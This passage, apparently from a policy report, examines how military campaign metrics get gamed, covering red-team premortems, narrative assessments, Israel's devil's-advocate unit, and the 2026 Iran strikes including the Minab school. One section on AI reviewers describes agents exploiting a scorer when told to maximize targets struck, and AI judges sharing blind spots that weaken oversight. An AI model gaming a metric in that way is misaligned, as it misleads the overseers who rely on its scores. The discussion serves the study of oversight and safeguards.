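2. The chair tells the team that a year has passed, the score has risen every month and the objective has failed. Each member spends 15 minutes alone writing down how that happened.
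3. Members read out their explanations, starting with the most junior. Nobody argues until the list is complete.
4. For each explanation, the team names an observation that would reveal the problem and a person who could make it.
5. The team recommends using the metric as it is, adding checks, using it only for information, or dropping it.
6. The officer responsible for the metric answers every point in writing within ten working days. Until then, nobody may use it to rank, train or reward anything.

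Six or seven people are enough for the red team. It should include the clerk who will fill in the returns, who probably knows more about the shortcuts than anyone else in the room. It should also include an officer from a unit that the metric will score, an intelligence analyst who plays the enemy, a specialist who speaks the local language, a diplomat who knows what the government wants, and an engineer who knows how the ranking software uses the score. The metric's designers can answer questions, but they should leave before the team decides on its recommendation.

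Manheim warns against closing every loophole with a detailed rule, because people lose the freedom to find better methods. A ban on striking the same site twice in a week would prevent padding of the strike count, but it would also protect a launcher the enemy had repaired overnight.

The finished list is also a guide to cheating, so the team should guard it as closely as a list of held-out indicators.

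### Targets struck per day

Suppose the army in the border war proposes to judge its air campaign by the number of targets struck per day. The objective is for residents to live safely at home and for the neighbour's government to keep the militia away from the border. A premortem might produce this list:

| How the count could rise without political gain | Observation that would reveal it |
|---|---|
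| Staff list each hut in a depot as a separate target | The number of separate sites struck stays flat |
| Crews hit sites they have already destroyed | Strikes repeat at the same coordinates, and images show no repairs |
| Planners choose empty positions because they are easy | Surveillance saw nobody there in the two days before the strike |
| Planners put off difficult targets | The most important targets stay on the list for weeks |
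| Analysts accept weaker evidence | A second analyst, working without the first one's notes, rejects more targets |
| The militia builds decoys | Images after the strike show no weapon parts or secondary explosions |
| The militia is growing and so offers more targets | New positions appear faster than old ones disappear |
| Strikes continue where the neighbour has begun to enforce the ban | Foreign observers report government patrols in the area |

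Nobody has to cheat for the count to mislead. A growing militia would raise it even if every pilot and analyst were scrupulous.

Suppose the official count rises from 40 a day in the first week to 60 in the sixth. The team checks a sample of strikes and estimates that split targets, repeat strikes and empty positions made up 10 of the 40 but 42 of the 60. The number of separate, occupied sites struck has therefore fallen from 30 a day to 18, while the official count has risen by half.

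The team might recommend keeping the count for ordering bombs but removing it from target rankings and promotion reports. Replacing it with "separate, occupied sites struck per day" would fix the problems in several rows of the table. But that number could still rise because the militia was growing, and it would not show whether any family had gone home.

### Challenging the story during a campaign

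The red team starts each monthly campaign review by asking the staff to state in one sentence what they think the numbers mean, such as "the militia is running out of launchers". It then reads the original reports from three districts: the one the staff think is going best, the one they think is going worst, and one drawn at random. Team members should read these reports before they see the staff's slides, because the slides would influence what they look for.

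In War on the Rocks' *Are We Winning Yet?*, the historian Mark Stout recalls hearing that a researcher had been offered 47 terabytes of metrics from Afghanistan. Stout wants outside experts to have any data they ask for without being overwhelmed by it. He would recruit former commanders, historians, sociologists and perhaps investigative journalists, none of them under the commander's authority. He compares the problem to the distinction intelligence analysts draw between secrets, which have an answer somebody is hiding, and mysteries, which depend on what people have yet to do. More surveillance may find a hidden launcher, but it cannot show whether the militia will accept a ban its leaders are still arguing about.

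The team can ask the same questions every month:

- What else could have produced these numbers?
- Which of them would look different if the militia were winning?
- What has got worse that nobody counts?
- Which warnings in the district reports are missing from the summary?
- How would the militia's commander describe the past month?

A written dissent should fit on two pages. In it, the red team quotes the claim it disputes, gives another explanation with a probability, and sets out the evidence on both sides. The team also predicts what people should see by a certain date if the dissent is right, and suggests a cheap precaution. For example, it might put a 35 per cent chance on the militia saving its ammunition until the troops leave, predict that supply convoys will still be crossing the mountains on 15 March, and advise the government to keep the border shelters open. The team should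 also record how many members hold this view and how many are arguing it because the chair asked them to.

The chief of operations then has five working days to reply, or less if an urgent decision depends on the answer. He can accept the dissent and change the assessment, take the precaution while he checks, or reject it and name the evidence that would change his mind. If he does not answer, the dissent goes to the defence minister with his reply space blank. On 15 March, the team checks the convoys and records who was right.

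### Narrative judgement instead of scorecards

A red team can do little with reports that contain only scores. A regional command in Afghanistan once required its units to report more than 400 kinds of figures, and in 2011 an assessment officer in Kabul said the total across the country was over 2,000. Ben Connable, a former Marine intelligence officer then at the research organization RAND, interviewed about 300 people who prepared or received assessments of the war, and none described the process as useful for making decisions.

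According to a *Strategic Studies Quarterly* review of Connable's 2012 monograph, *Embracing the Fog of War*, his main criticism is that headquarters used a centralized system to measure a war that local units were fighting in very different places. The reviewer adds that a rise in roadside bombs might be the last effort of a retreating enemy in one village and a sign of insurgents settling in among residents of another. Even a perfect count would not help, because the total combines good news and bad.

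In *Why Operations Assessments Fail*, Schroden (2011) concluded that trying to measure progress in Afghanistan was doing more harm than good. In *Operations Assessment in Afghanistan Is Broken*, Downes-Martin (2011) called the process untrustworthy and a risk to the credibility of commanders who endorsed its results, but he thought regional commanders had the authority to fix it.

Connable prefers accounts like one that American advisers wrote in February 1968 in Phong Dinh, a province in Vietnam's Mekong Delta. The advisers described serious threats to the mission and recommended local remedies. Because they could choose what to write about, they had less reason to invent answers than an adviser who had to complete a form for every hamlet. Connable considers such reports subjective but probably more accurate than the body count.

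The system Schroden helped design for General Allen in Kabul combined narrative with fixed standards. Subordinate commands rated the campaign's main tasks against five written descriptions, which for security ranged from "not secure" to fully secured. Similar scales covered government, the economy and the influence of neighbouring countries. Most of the form was space for explaining the ratings, and commands could leave out anything they did not feel able to judge. Allen's assessment group presented each command's rating separately, beside the words of the standard, so that disagreements stayed visible. It used no traffic-light colours, which, as Mushen and Schroden point out, hide the data and judgement behind them.

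Each subordinate commander also wrote Allen a personal letter of one or two pages, which the assessment group saw only if the commander's headquarters did not object. Allen's own staff wrote prose answers to seven broad questions, such as whether Afghan forces could secure the country. They had to support their answers with facts and say whether they expected progress or setbacks over the next six months. The first round, in January 2012, identified 11 serious risks to the mission. The five most important went to a conference where commanders spent most of the day in discussion. In mid-2013 the command dropped the ratings but kept the questions.

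Context can still disappear as reports move up. If a warning must pass through three headquarters, and each forwards it 70 per cent of the time, only about a third of warnings reach the top. The simplest remedy is to attach the original report to every summary, so that a reader in the capital can open it. Each headquarters may add its own judgement but should not rewrite the judgement of the headquarters below it.

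Local commanders should also state how confident they are and why. "The militia has left the eastern valley" is much less useful than "I think it is 70 per cent likely that the militia has left the eastern valley; two patrols found nobody, but we could not reach the northern villages". From the second version, a minister can see that the next patrol should go north. The assessment cell can later score these estimates as it would its own forecasts.

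### Objections to narrative reports

Narratives are hard to compare because one colonel may call "fragile" what another calls "improving", and neither word can be plotted on a graph. In Afghanistan, new units tended to report that their area was in worse shape than their predecessors had said, then describe steady improvement until they went home. The next unit then did the same. Written standards reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. An outgoing and an incoming commander could also assess the same district independently in the same week. If they disagree by two levels on a five-level scale, the past year's apparent progress may mostly reflect differences in the commanders' temperaments.

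Optimism is the more serious objection, because a commander can exaggerate in prose as easily as in numbers, and descriptive wording can't be audited. Mushen and Schroden observed that assessments sent "up and out" to policymakers were often more optimistic than those commanders used for their own planning, or even contradicted them. A red team should therefore ask for both versions and compare them. The Kabul system also left commands assessing their own work. Its designers tried to compensate by asking several commands and staff sections the same question, which helps if their interests differ, but all of them wanted the campaign to succeed.

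Stout would go further than Schroden and let experts give judgements they cannot fully explain. Experienced people sometimes recognize that a war is failing before they can say why, and a commander should listen to them. But a minister who receives two opposite intuitions has no way to choose between them, so a red team's written dissent should give reasons and a prediction that someone can check.

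### Research on structured dissent

The evidence for premortems is weaker than their popularity suggests. In a 2007 article for *Harvard Business Review*, Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. He cited *Back to the Future* (1989), a study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington of how people explain events. People gave more reasons when they took the outcome as certain, but the experiments did not test whether those reasons were correct. For a metric premortem, this supports telling the team that the objective has failed, rather than that it might fail, but the 30 per cent figure does not estimate how many more flaws the team will find.

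Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 people to evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Running a premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did. This effect would be valuable in an overconfident headquarters, although lower confidence does not itself improve a plan.

In a 1990 meta-analysis of research on devil's advocacy, Charles Schwenk found that decision-makers did better when they received a critique along with an expert's recommendation than when they received the recommendation alone. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) found that groups of business students using devil's advocacy made better recommendations than groups seeking consensus, but the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to keep working together. A commander may therefore disband a useful red team because meetings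 are more pleasant without it.

Real disagreement seems to work better than assigned disagreement. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) put 201 managers and employees into groups of three and watched what information they asked for. Groups whose members started with different preferences avoided one-sided searches better than groups that used a devil's advocate. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that a person who sincerely disagreed prompted more original thinking than one playing a role, and that the role-player could even lead people to produce more arguments for their original view.

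These were short exercises, mostly about business or personal decisions, so they don't show how many bad military metrics a red team would catch. They still support recruiting people who already doubt the campaign, and recording whether dissenters believe each objection they raise.

### Israel's devil's-advocate unit

Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel in October 1973. An official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, blamed military intelligence for clinging to a mistaken theory. Israel then set up a small intelligence unit to argue against the prevailing assessment. The unit's name, Ipcha Mistabra, is Aramaic for, roughly, "the opposite is more likely."

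Fifty years later, the unit was arguing against the belief that Hamas, which governed Gaza, did not want a major war. Its head warned four times in three weeks that Hamas could soon start a confrontation, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, citing Israel's Channel 12. Two of the warnings were papers sent in late September to all the senior decision-makers in the army and the government. According to The Cipher Brief's *One year later lessons from Israel's October 7 intelligence failures*, the papers argued that Hamas's worldview had changed and that an attack was coming soon, but senior officials ignored them. On 7 October 2023, Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted 251.

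By then the unit had only a handful of staff. Bar (2024), in *7 October*, writes that it had lost officers, that its commander held a lower rank than before, and that it no longer mattered. Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, describe warnings from junior analysts and border sentries that their superiors also disregarded.

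The Israeli military's inquiries, reported by The Jerusalem Post, found that Hamas had come close to launching a mass invasion in April 2022, October 2022 and April 2023 without Israeli intelligence noticing. Investigators thought the main failure was that nobody at any level had seriously considered such an invasion. A quiet border could mean that Hamas was afraid to attack or that it was preparing to, and the same ambiguity misled the American command in Vietnam. The reported warning of a "confrontation" was also less specific than a warning of a mass invasion, so even an official who believed it might have prepared for rockets.

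The unit's warning was broadly correct and had reached the right readers in time for at least some precautions. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone had to answer it. A rule could have required the head of military intelligence to reply within days and to say what he would expect to see if the unit were right. That might not have changed his mind, but it would at least have made him look at the border with that possibility in mind.

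The warnings look more decisive in hindsight than they could have seemed at the time, because officials expect a devil's advocate to disagree. Suppose an attack comes in one month out of 100, and the unit warns in 80 per cent of the months before an attack and 10 per cent of the others. After a warning, the chance of an attack is about 7 per cent. That is enough to justify cancelling some leave and checking the fence cameras, but not calling up the reserves. If the unit warned every month because that was its job, the chance after a warning would still be 1 per cent. A red team should therefore record all its warnings, including the wrong ones, and be willing to report that it has found nothing.

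The Cipher Brief concludes that agencies should train every analyst to test assumptions instead of relying on a few official contrarians. Wider training would help, particularly if it taught senior officers how to respond to a sentry who disagrees with them. Agencies would still need a team that has time to build a full case and is entitled to a reply.

### AI systems as red-team members

An AI system can broaden the review with little extra effort. It can run a metric premortem a hundred times, playing a tired clerk, an ambitious colonel or a militia commander, and it risks no promotion by criticizing the metric. Staff could also use an agent to attack the metric directly by giving it a simulated campaign, telling it to maximize targets struck per day and watching what it does. An agent's tendency to exploit a scorer is dangerous in a planning tool but useful here, because the team wants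 to find the exploits first.

Software offers the clearest evidence that such reviewers can help. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model to criticize computer code and found that it caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. It also reported some bugs that did not exist, though people working with the model made fewer false reports than the model alone. Running a program can show whether a bug is real, but a claim that the militia is waiting for the troops to leave is much harder to check. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, argues that nobody can verify an AI system's plans or its predictions of enemy intent in advance, and that even the outcome may not show whether they were sound, since a good plan can fail and a bad one can succeed. People therefore have to keep questioning such output, and Pfaff warns that they pay less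 attention as a system becomes more reliable. The same would apply to an AI reviewer that was usually right.

The reviewer may also miss what the system under review missed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own. It also found, as Kim, Garg and colleagues did, that more capable models tended to make similar errors. A hundred premortems by one model, or by five, may contain many versions of the same few ideas. When Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave creativity tests to people and a range of language models, the models' answers were far more alike than the people's.

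Suppose a human team finds 60 per cent of a metric's flaws and an AI system also finds 60 per cent. If their misses are unrelated, together they will find 84 per cent. If the AI system misses three-quarters of what the people miss, together they will find only 70 per cent. A headquarters can measure this overlap by giving both the same set of metrics whose flaws are already known. It should write new examples, because any current model's training data will include accounts of the body count.

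The human members should finish their private lists before they see the AI system's, or they will spend the session editing its suggestions. The reviewing model should come from a different developer than the system under review, which may reduce the overlap somewhat. It should read the original district reports without seeing the other system's reasoning. Staff who have only five days to answer a dissent cannot deal with 200 machine-written objections, so a member of the team should choose the few worth pursuing, check the evidence and sign them.

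## Keeping the safeguards working at wartime speed

A chief of operations who takes the full five days to answer a dissent may answer it too late. At the pace of the first day of the Iran war, US forces would have struck another 5,000 targets in those five days. A safeguard can fail this way even if nobody weakens it, because commanders act before its results arrive.

### Minutes, days and months

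An officer can approve a strike in minutes. Analysts may need days to find out what it did, because they have to wait for a satellite or drone to pass over, for smoke to clear and for other intelligence to come in. The enemy's government may take months to decide whether the damage changes the terms it will accept.

The number of recent strikes with unknown results is roughly the daily pace multiplied by the delay in assessing them. A force that strikes 400 targets a day and waits three days for each assessment has about 1,200 unassessed strikes at any time. If software doubles the pace, that number doubles too, unless assessment also gets faster. A shortage of analysts makes the delay grow. If they can assess only 250 of the 400 daily strikes, the backlog grows by 150 a day and reaches 5,700 after 38 days. A strike on the last day would then wait about 23 days for its turn.

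American damage assessment has three stages. After a strike on a radar station, for example, analysts first establish whether the bomb hit and what it broke, then whether the radar still works, and finally whether the air defence network can still track aircraft without it. The final stage comes closest to measuring an effect, and it needs the most evidence.

Delays in assessing bomb damage predate AI. GAO's *Military Operations* (2004) reviewed the bombing campaigns in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Better communications and precision weapons had helped, but the military still had trouble getting timely, high-quality analyses of bomb damage, partly because it lacked trained analysts. Commanders who don't know whether a target is destroyed have to bomb it again or risk sending troops past it. GAO recommended that the Pentagon address "continuing problems with battle damage assessments", and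 the Pentagon generally agreed.

However, faster damage assessment would not have warned Washington of the main danger in Iraq. Baghdad fell three weeks after the invasion began in March 2003, and the insurgency that followed lasted for years.

### The pace in Iran

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, working from a list that US Central Command had long kept, according to CSIS. After the tenth day the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day because aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. CSIS thinks the original list was also running out. In total, US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day. The Department of War says 4,000 of these were dynamic targets, which appeared when aircraft were already in the air.

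Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) compares the pace of strikes in Iran with earlier wars. The United States and Israel together struck about 1,000 targets a day in the first four days. Israel averaged 478 a day in the first weeks of its 2023 bombing of Gaza, and the United States averaged just under 20 a day in Yemen in 2025. The closest match is Lebanon in September 2024, where Israel reported striking 1,600 targets on the first day but only 280 on a day later that week. These comparisons are rough because armed forces count targets in different ways.

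By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that the list of designated targets in Iran was mostly exhausted (O'Connor, 2026). The Strait of Hormuz was still in dispute. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, who thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

### The strike on the Minab school

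On the first morning of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. Other counts are lower, and *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) gives more than 120 children. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) explains that the school had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall was built between 2013 and 2016.

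| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | A wall separates the school from the base |
| 2019 | A US intelligence analyst notes changes at the site |
| 28 February 2026 | The missile strikes the school |
| Within a week | Two stages of damage assessment point to US responsibility |
| 11 March | Newspapers report a preliminary finding of US fault |
| April | Central Command receives the investigator's report |
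| Early July | Nobody has ordered the third stage of damage assessment |
| 17 September | News outlets report the UN mission's findings |
| 26 November | The Pentagon has still not released its own |

The 2019 note never reached the commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes reporting by the Los Angeles Times, says the analyst recorded the note in a tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years late.

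Commanders did receive other warnings. CNN's sources say that senior officers bypassed alerts that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date, for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says the alerts were part of the platform that staff used to develop targets. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that a targeter's work only starts with imagery. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the laws of war require.

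Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* gives two explanations for the missing third stage. One source said the Pentagon was "in damage control". A year earlier, a third-stage analysis by the Defense Intelligence Agency had contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. A US official said instead that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage. Either way, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigation had learned. Other commanders, who were still launching strikes, could have used this information, and better satellites would not have shortened their wait.

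The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of "launching an indiscriminate attack" (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The mission rejected the possibility that the missile had been meant for the base next door. This fits reports that an outdated database still listed the school building itself as a military site.

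The Pentagon has not formally accepted responsibility. In July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school. That month, Trump told Fox News he did not think there could be a conclusive report.

### What AI did and what people allege

Much of the commentary on Minab treats it as a failure of AI. The public evidence supports a narrower account:

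| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| Central Command used the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons | Established, on the word of senior officials |
| Maven included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic | Well supported by several news reports |
| Outdated data led US forces to treat the school as a military site | Well supported by leaks from the inquiry, but unconfirmed by the Pentagon |
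| Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | Reported from unnamed sources |
| Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day | Reported, but doubtful |
| AI selected the school or moved it up the list | Alleged, with no public evidence either way |

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports the officials' description of Maven. Claude is one component of the system, and Defense One corrected early accounts that made it sound like the whole. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Investigators examined whether AI models or other technical tools were to blame for the school's selection. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list.

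The claim about 1,000 targets, which The Decoder repeats from earlier press reports, is hard to reconcile with CSIS's account of a long-standing list. Software may have ranked or checked targets that people had nominated years before, or matched weapons to them, and a journalist could easily describe that as suggesting targets.

Even on this narrower account, automation may have contributed. If Maven ranked an entry from a bad database, it may have made the entry look more reliable than it was. It may also have let the work move so fast that nobody stopped to check. Both are plausible, but only the unreleased inquiry could show whether either happened. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether the Pentagon had used Maven to identify the school, Air Force Times reported.

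### The case that speed and precision improved

Officials say AI helped them fight better. Cooper said in March that AI tools let leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". After the April ceasefire, General Caine said the force was ready to resume with the same "speed and precision".

There is a good case for speed against dynamic targets, such as a launcher that has just left a tunnel. A staff that takes an hour to compare images will usually lose it. If the launcher was about to fire at a city, a quick strike also protects civilians. The pace of the first four days had few precedents, though a long-prepared target list and a large number of aircraft helped make it possible.

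The case on precision is weaker because the word covers two things. A missile is precise if it lands where the crew aimed it, but the accuracy that matters to ministers also requires that the target was what the crew believed it to be. The UN mission's finding suggests that the missile in Minab landed where the crew aimed it.

Mitchell (2026), in *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today*, reports a related distinction that Paul Damchik, an Army intelligence adviser, made at a conference in November. Damchik said that automated target recognition has "really earned its place" but that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today". Identifying a ship in a photograph is a recognition task, while working out that a former naval building now holds classrooms is closer to analysis.

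Evidence from earlier use is inconclusive. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where harm increased after its introduction. The United States was also bombing Somalia more often in those years, so the increase may have had other causes. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told Newsweek that a force cannot know whether AI tools are making things better or worse if it does not assess the effects of the operations that use them. Officials could be right about precision, but the Pentagon has published no comparison of error rates with and without Maven that would let outsiders check.

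### A time budget for review

Suppose that a proper review takes 20 minutes. The reviewer checks the age of the images, looks for signs of civilians, and compares the strike with the limits that ministers have set. This is the daily cost in staff hours:

| Targets a day | Reviewing every target | Reviewing a 10 per cent sample |
|---|---|---|
| 342, the average in Iran | 114 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 333 | 33 |
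| 5,000 | 1,667 | 167 |

With 12-hour shifts and no breaks, reviewing 1,000 targets a day takes 28 reviewers, and reviewing 5,000 takes 139. If only two officers are on duty at all times, they have less than three minutes for each of 1,000 targets. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. A three-minute approval illustrates their concern.

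Targets chosen in advance are easier to recheck because the work can be spread over the weeks before the war. If the first day's list existed a month before the war, one reviewer working 11 hours a day could have rechecked all 1,000 entries in that month. Even 28 reviewers is a small team for a command running an air war. Wartime speed is therefore a poor excuse for leaving a seven-year-old image unchecked on the opening day.

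Dynamic targets are harder to review. There were only about 105 a day in Iran, so spending 20 minutes on each would have taken about 35 staff hours a day, but many would have moved before the review was finished. For these, the force has to rely on limits it set beforehand and on reviews afterwards.

Sampling saves time but gives up some protection. If 1 per cent of a long list is wrong, a random sample of 100 targets has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one error. If reviewers miss a fifth of the errors in the sample, the chance of finding one falls to 55 per cent. Drawing a new sample each day for three days raises the chance that the samples contain at least one error to 95 per cent.

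A random sample of 100 targets from 1,000 is enough to reveal that a process is failing, but any particular school on the list has only a 10 per cent chance of being checked. A better plan is to review every target with a known warning sign and sample the rest. If 150 of the 1,000 have images more than a year old, checking them all takes 50 hours, and checking a random 100 of the others takes another 33. This is a quarter of the time a full review would take, and it would have caught an entry like the one for Minab.

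More staff time does not make a political effect appear sooner. An indicator that takes 30 days to measure gives one reading in a 38-day campaign. At the average pace of the Iran campaign, the force would have struck more than 10,000 of its 13,000 targets before that reading arrived. One reading cannot show a trend, so staff need to take a baseline before the fighting starts. In the border war, strikes are limited to 60 days, so the cabinet gets two readings before it has to vote.

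### Safeguards that do not wait for a meeting

Some safeguards can take effect during the war without anyone having to make time for them. Limits built into software are the fastest, provided they block an action instead of warning about it. The alerts before Minab were warnings, and busy commanders could ignore them. A blocking rule would keep any target with images more than a year old out of the strike plan until a named official outside the operations staff released it. The software would record who released it and why.

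Armed forces already keep no-strike lists of hospitals, schools and other protected places, so hard limits of this kind have a long record, but a list protects only the places that someone has entered correctly. Since Minab, the military and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven so that it rechecks underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven still cannot correct the official database, and more flags will not help much if commanders can bypass them, as they reportedly did before. Limits on how many options a program searches, or on how much one indicator can add to a score, have no published record in combat.

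Tax authorities have used random audits for decades. The nearest wartime practice is Ukraine's review of drone footage. It covers every claim, but it tests whether a drone hit its target, not whether the target was worth hitting. In a fast campaign, software should draw the sample and send it directly to the assessment cell, so that no commander can postpone the audit during a busy week.

An automatic slowdown would link the pace of strikes to held-out indicators. Suppose the count of destroyed launchers in the border war rises for a week, but shelling of the border districts does not fall and the number of phones connecting there at night does not rise. The planning software would then halve the number of new targets it releases each day until an official named by the cabinet has investigated the discrepancy. Defence against incoming fire would be exempt.

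Such a rule will sometimes react to noise. If a daily check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, and the days are independent, a 38-day campaign has an 86 per cent chance of at least one. Requiring two alarms in a row cuts that to about 8 per cent but delays the response to a real problem by a day. Each slowdown also gives commanders a clue to which indicators are held out.

No armed force is known to have tried a rule that slows the pace of strikes. Stock exchanges have used similar rules to halt trading, with mixed results. American exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when the main index falls 7 per cent, and did so four times in March 2020. China introduced a similar rule in January 2016 but suspended it within a week, because investors seemed to be rushing to sell before trading stopped. A commander who expected a slowdown might likewise rush strikes, so the rule should reduce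 the pace in steps and count strikes from the preceding few days.

Pausing a system is the bluntest of these tools. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Hudson (2026) proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should automatically suspend the AI system involved from comparable missions and lead to an independent review and a public explanation. He borrows the idea from the "error budget" in software engineering, where a team that exceeds an agreed level of failure stops releasing new versions until it has fixed the cause. The Red Cross has recommended retesting or suspending military AI when doubts arise about its reliability, safety or legality. Hudson notes that the House bill on AI in targeting does not contain an automatic pause.

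Suspending a tool need not stop the war, because planners can return to slower methods. The US military already does something similar with aircraft. It grounded its Osprey fleet for three months after a crash off Japan in November 2023 killed eight people. After Minab, a rule like Hudson's could have taken effect within a week, when early damage assessment pointed to an American strike. An enemy might stage or exaggerate civilian deaths to trigger a suspension. Requiring credible evidence from the force's own assessment reduces that danger, but also gives the force a reason not to carry out assessments.

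A pause scheduled in advance avoids this problem because nobody has to prove anything first. Ministers might stop new offensive strikes for 24 hours every two weeks and spend the time on the audits, the held-out indicators and the state of any talks. The closest precedents are bombing halts for diplomacy, such as the 37-day American pause in Vietnam that ended in January 1966. Those halts gave North Vietnam time to repair roads and move supplies. A one-day pause would give an enemy less time, but still some, so a commander in the middle of a battle would have a fair case for moving the date, though he should not be able to cancel the pause.

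Expiry dates put the burden of justification on whoever wants to continue. A commander's authority to strike dynamic targets without prior review could lapse every 72 hours unless a minister renews it after reading the latest audit. The US War Powers Resolution of 1973 sets a similar limit on a larger scale, generally giving a president 60 days to use force without approval from Congress. In 2011 the Obama administration kept bombing Libya past that limit, arguing that the operation did not amount to "hostilities". The authorization Congress passed after the September 2001 attacks had no expiry date, and presidents relied on it for more than twenty years. Because the person an expiry date restrains may also be able to interpret it, the date is stronger if the software stops accepting the old authorization once it passes.

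### The pressure to field AI quickly

A safeguard also has to keep up with changes in the software it covers. In January 2026 the Pentagon issued a strategy for what Hegseth called an "AI-first" force. It set a goal of deploying the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release and created a board that can waive requirements not set by law. In the strategy, the Pentagon accepts that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite pursue what its users want.

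During the Iran war, a March memo also gave Maven stable long-term funding (Bloomberg, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). By June the military was working on a tool built from AI agents that would offer commanders new target options "within seconds" (Tucker, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, 2026).

There are good reasons to hurry. Rivals can use a public model on the day it appears, and slow approval can leave soldiers with worse tools for years. Slow procurement delayed the replacement for the target database, and a modern system might have connected the analyst's 2019 note to the school's entry. Fast deployment also delivers repairs sooner, including the changes to Maven after Minab, and new models may behave better than the ones they replace. Some of the requirements the board waives are probably duplicates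 that protect nobody.

Thirty days is also enough for some kinds of testing. As with a quantilizer's baseline, testers need about 3,000 cases without a serious error to rule out a serious-error rate above one in a thousand. At 20 minutes each, that takes 1,000 staff hours, or three people working 11 hours a day for a month. The Pentagon can staff that if it starts with enough testers, but its testing office had just lost many of its own.

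A month is too short to gather evidence about political effects. If a force adopts a new model every two months, an effect that takes six months to appear will show up only after the model has been replaced two or three times, and assessors will be learning about software that the force no longer uses. Frequent replacement also means restarting the records that other safeguards depend on, such as the known rate of disaster in a baseline or the correlation between a score and the true result.

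The waiver board can remove most of the safeguards that are set by Pentagon policy rather than statute. Each waiver may be reasonable, but if the board considers them one at a time, it may not notice that it has waived both an audit and the limit that the audit was meant to check. A sensible compromise would let the board act quickly but make every waiver expire after perhaps 90 days, send a copy to the assessment cell, and require the board to list all other waivers that apply to the same system. Ministers could also let a new model draft summaries after 30 days but keep it out of target ranking until it has had a longer trial alongside the old one.

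### How well each remedy is likely to last

The five remedies differ in how much staff time they need during a war and in how easily someone under pressure can switch them off. This ranking runs from the most durable to the least:

| Rank | Remedy | Likely point of failure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limiting how hard software pursues an indicator | A commander loosens or bypasses the limit | Mostly inference, from simulations |
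| 2 | Changing, withholding and re-weighting indicators | Changes come late, and secrets leak | Evidence from Ukraine for re-weighting; inference for withholding |
| 3 | Using several indicators | Staff merge them, or leaders quote the best one | Evidence from Vietnam |
| 4 | Independent assessment cell | It loses staff, data or access | Evidence from several wars and from the Pentagon since 2025 |
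| 5 | Red team | Nobody has to respond | Evidence from one well-documented failure, in Israel |

Limits rank first among the safeguards because they take almost no time to apply once staff have set them, and a program applies them as strictly to the thousandth target as to the first. The bypassed alerts at Minab are evidence against relying on warnings, and they suggest that a limit will hold only if the operations staff cannot remove it. Ranking limits first is a judgement, because no published case shows a blocking limit on optimization staying in place through a real campaign.

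Re-weighting has the best wartime record. Ukraine's points scheme has outlasted the people who started it, partly because whoever is in charge can use it to direct drone units towards their current priorities. A held-out indicator offers them no such benefit and may embarrass them, so it will probably be harder to keep.

Several indicators are easy to keep collecting because the police, hospitals and schools that supply them carry on working. The third place depends on someone keeping the results separate, which staff in Vietnam did not do.

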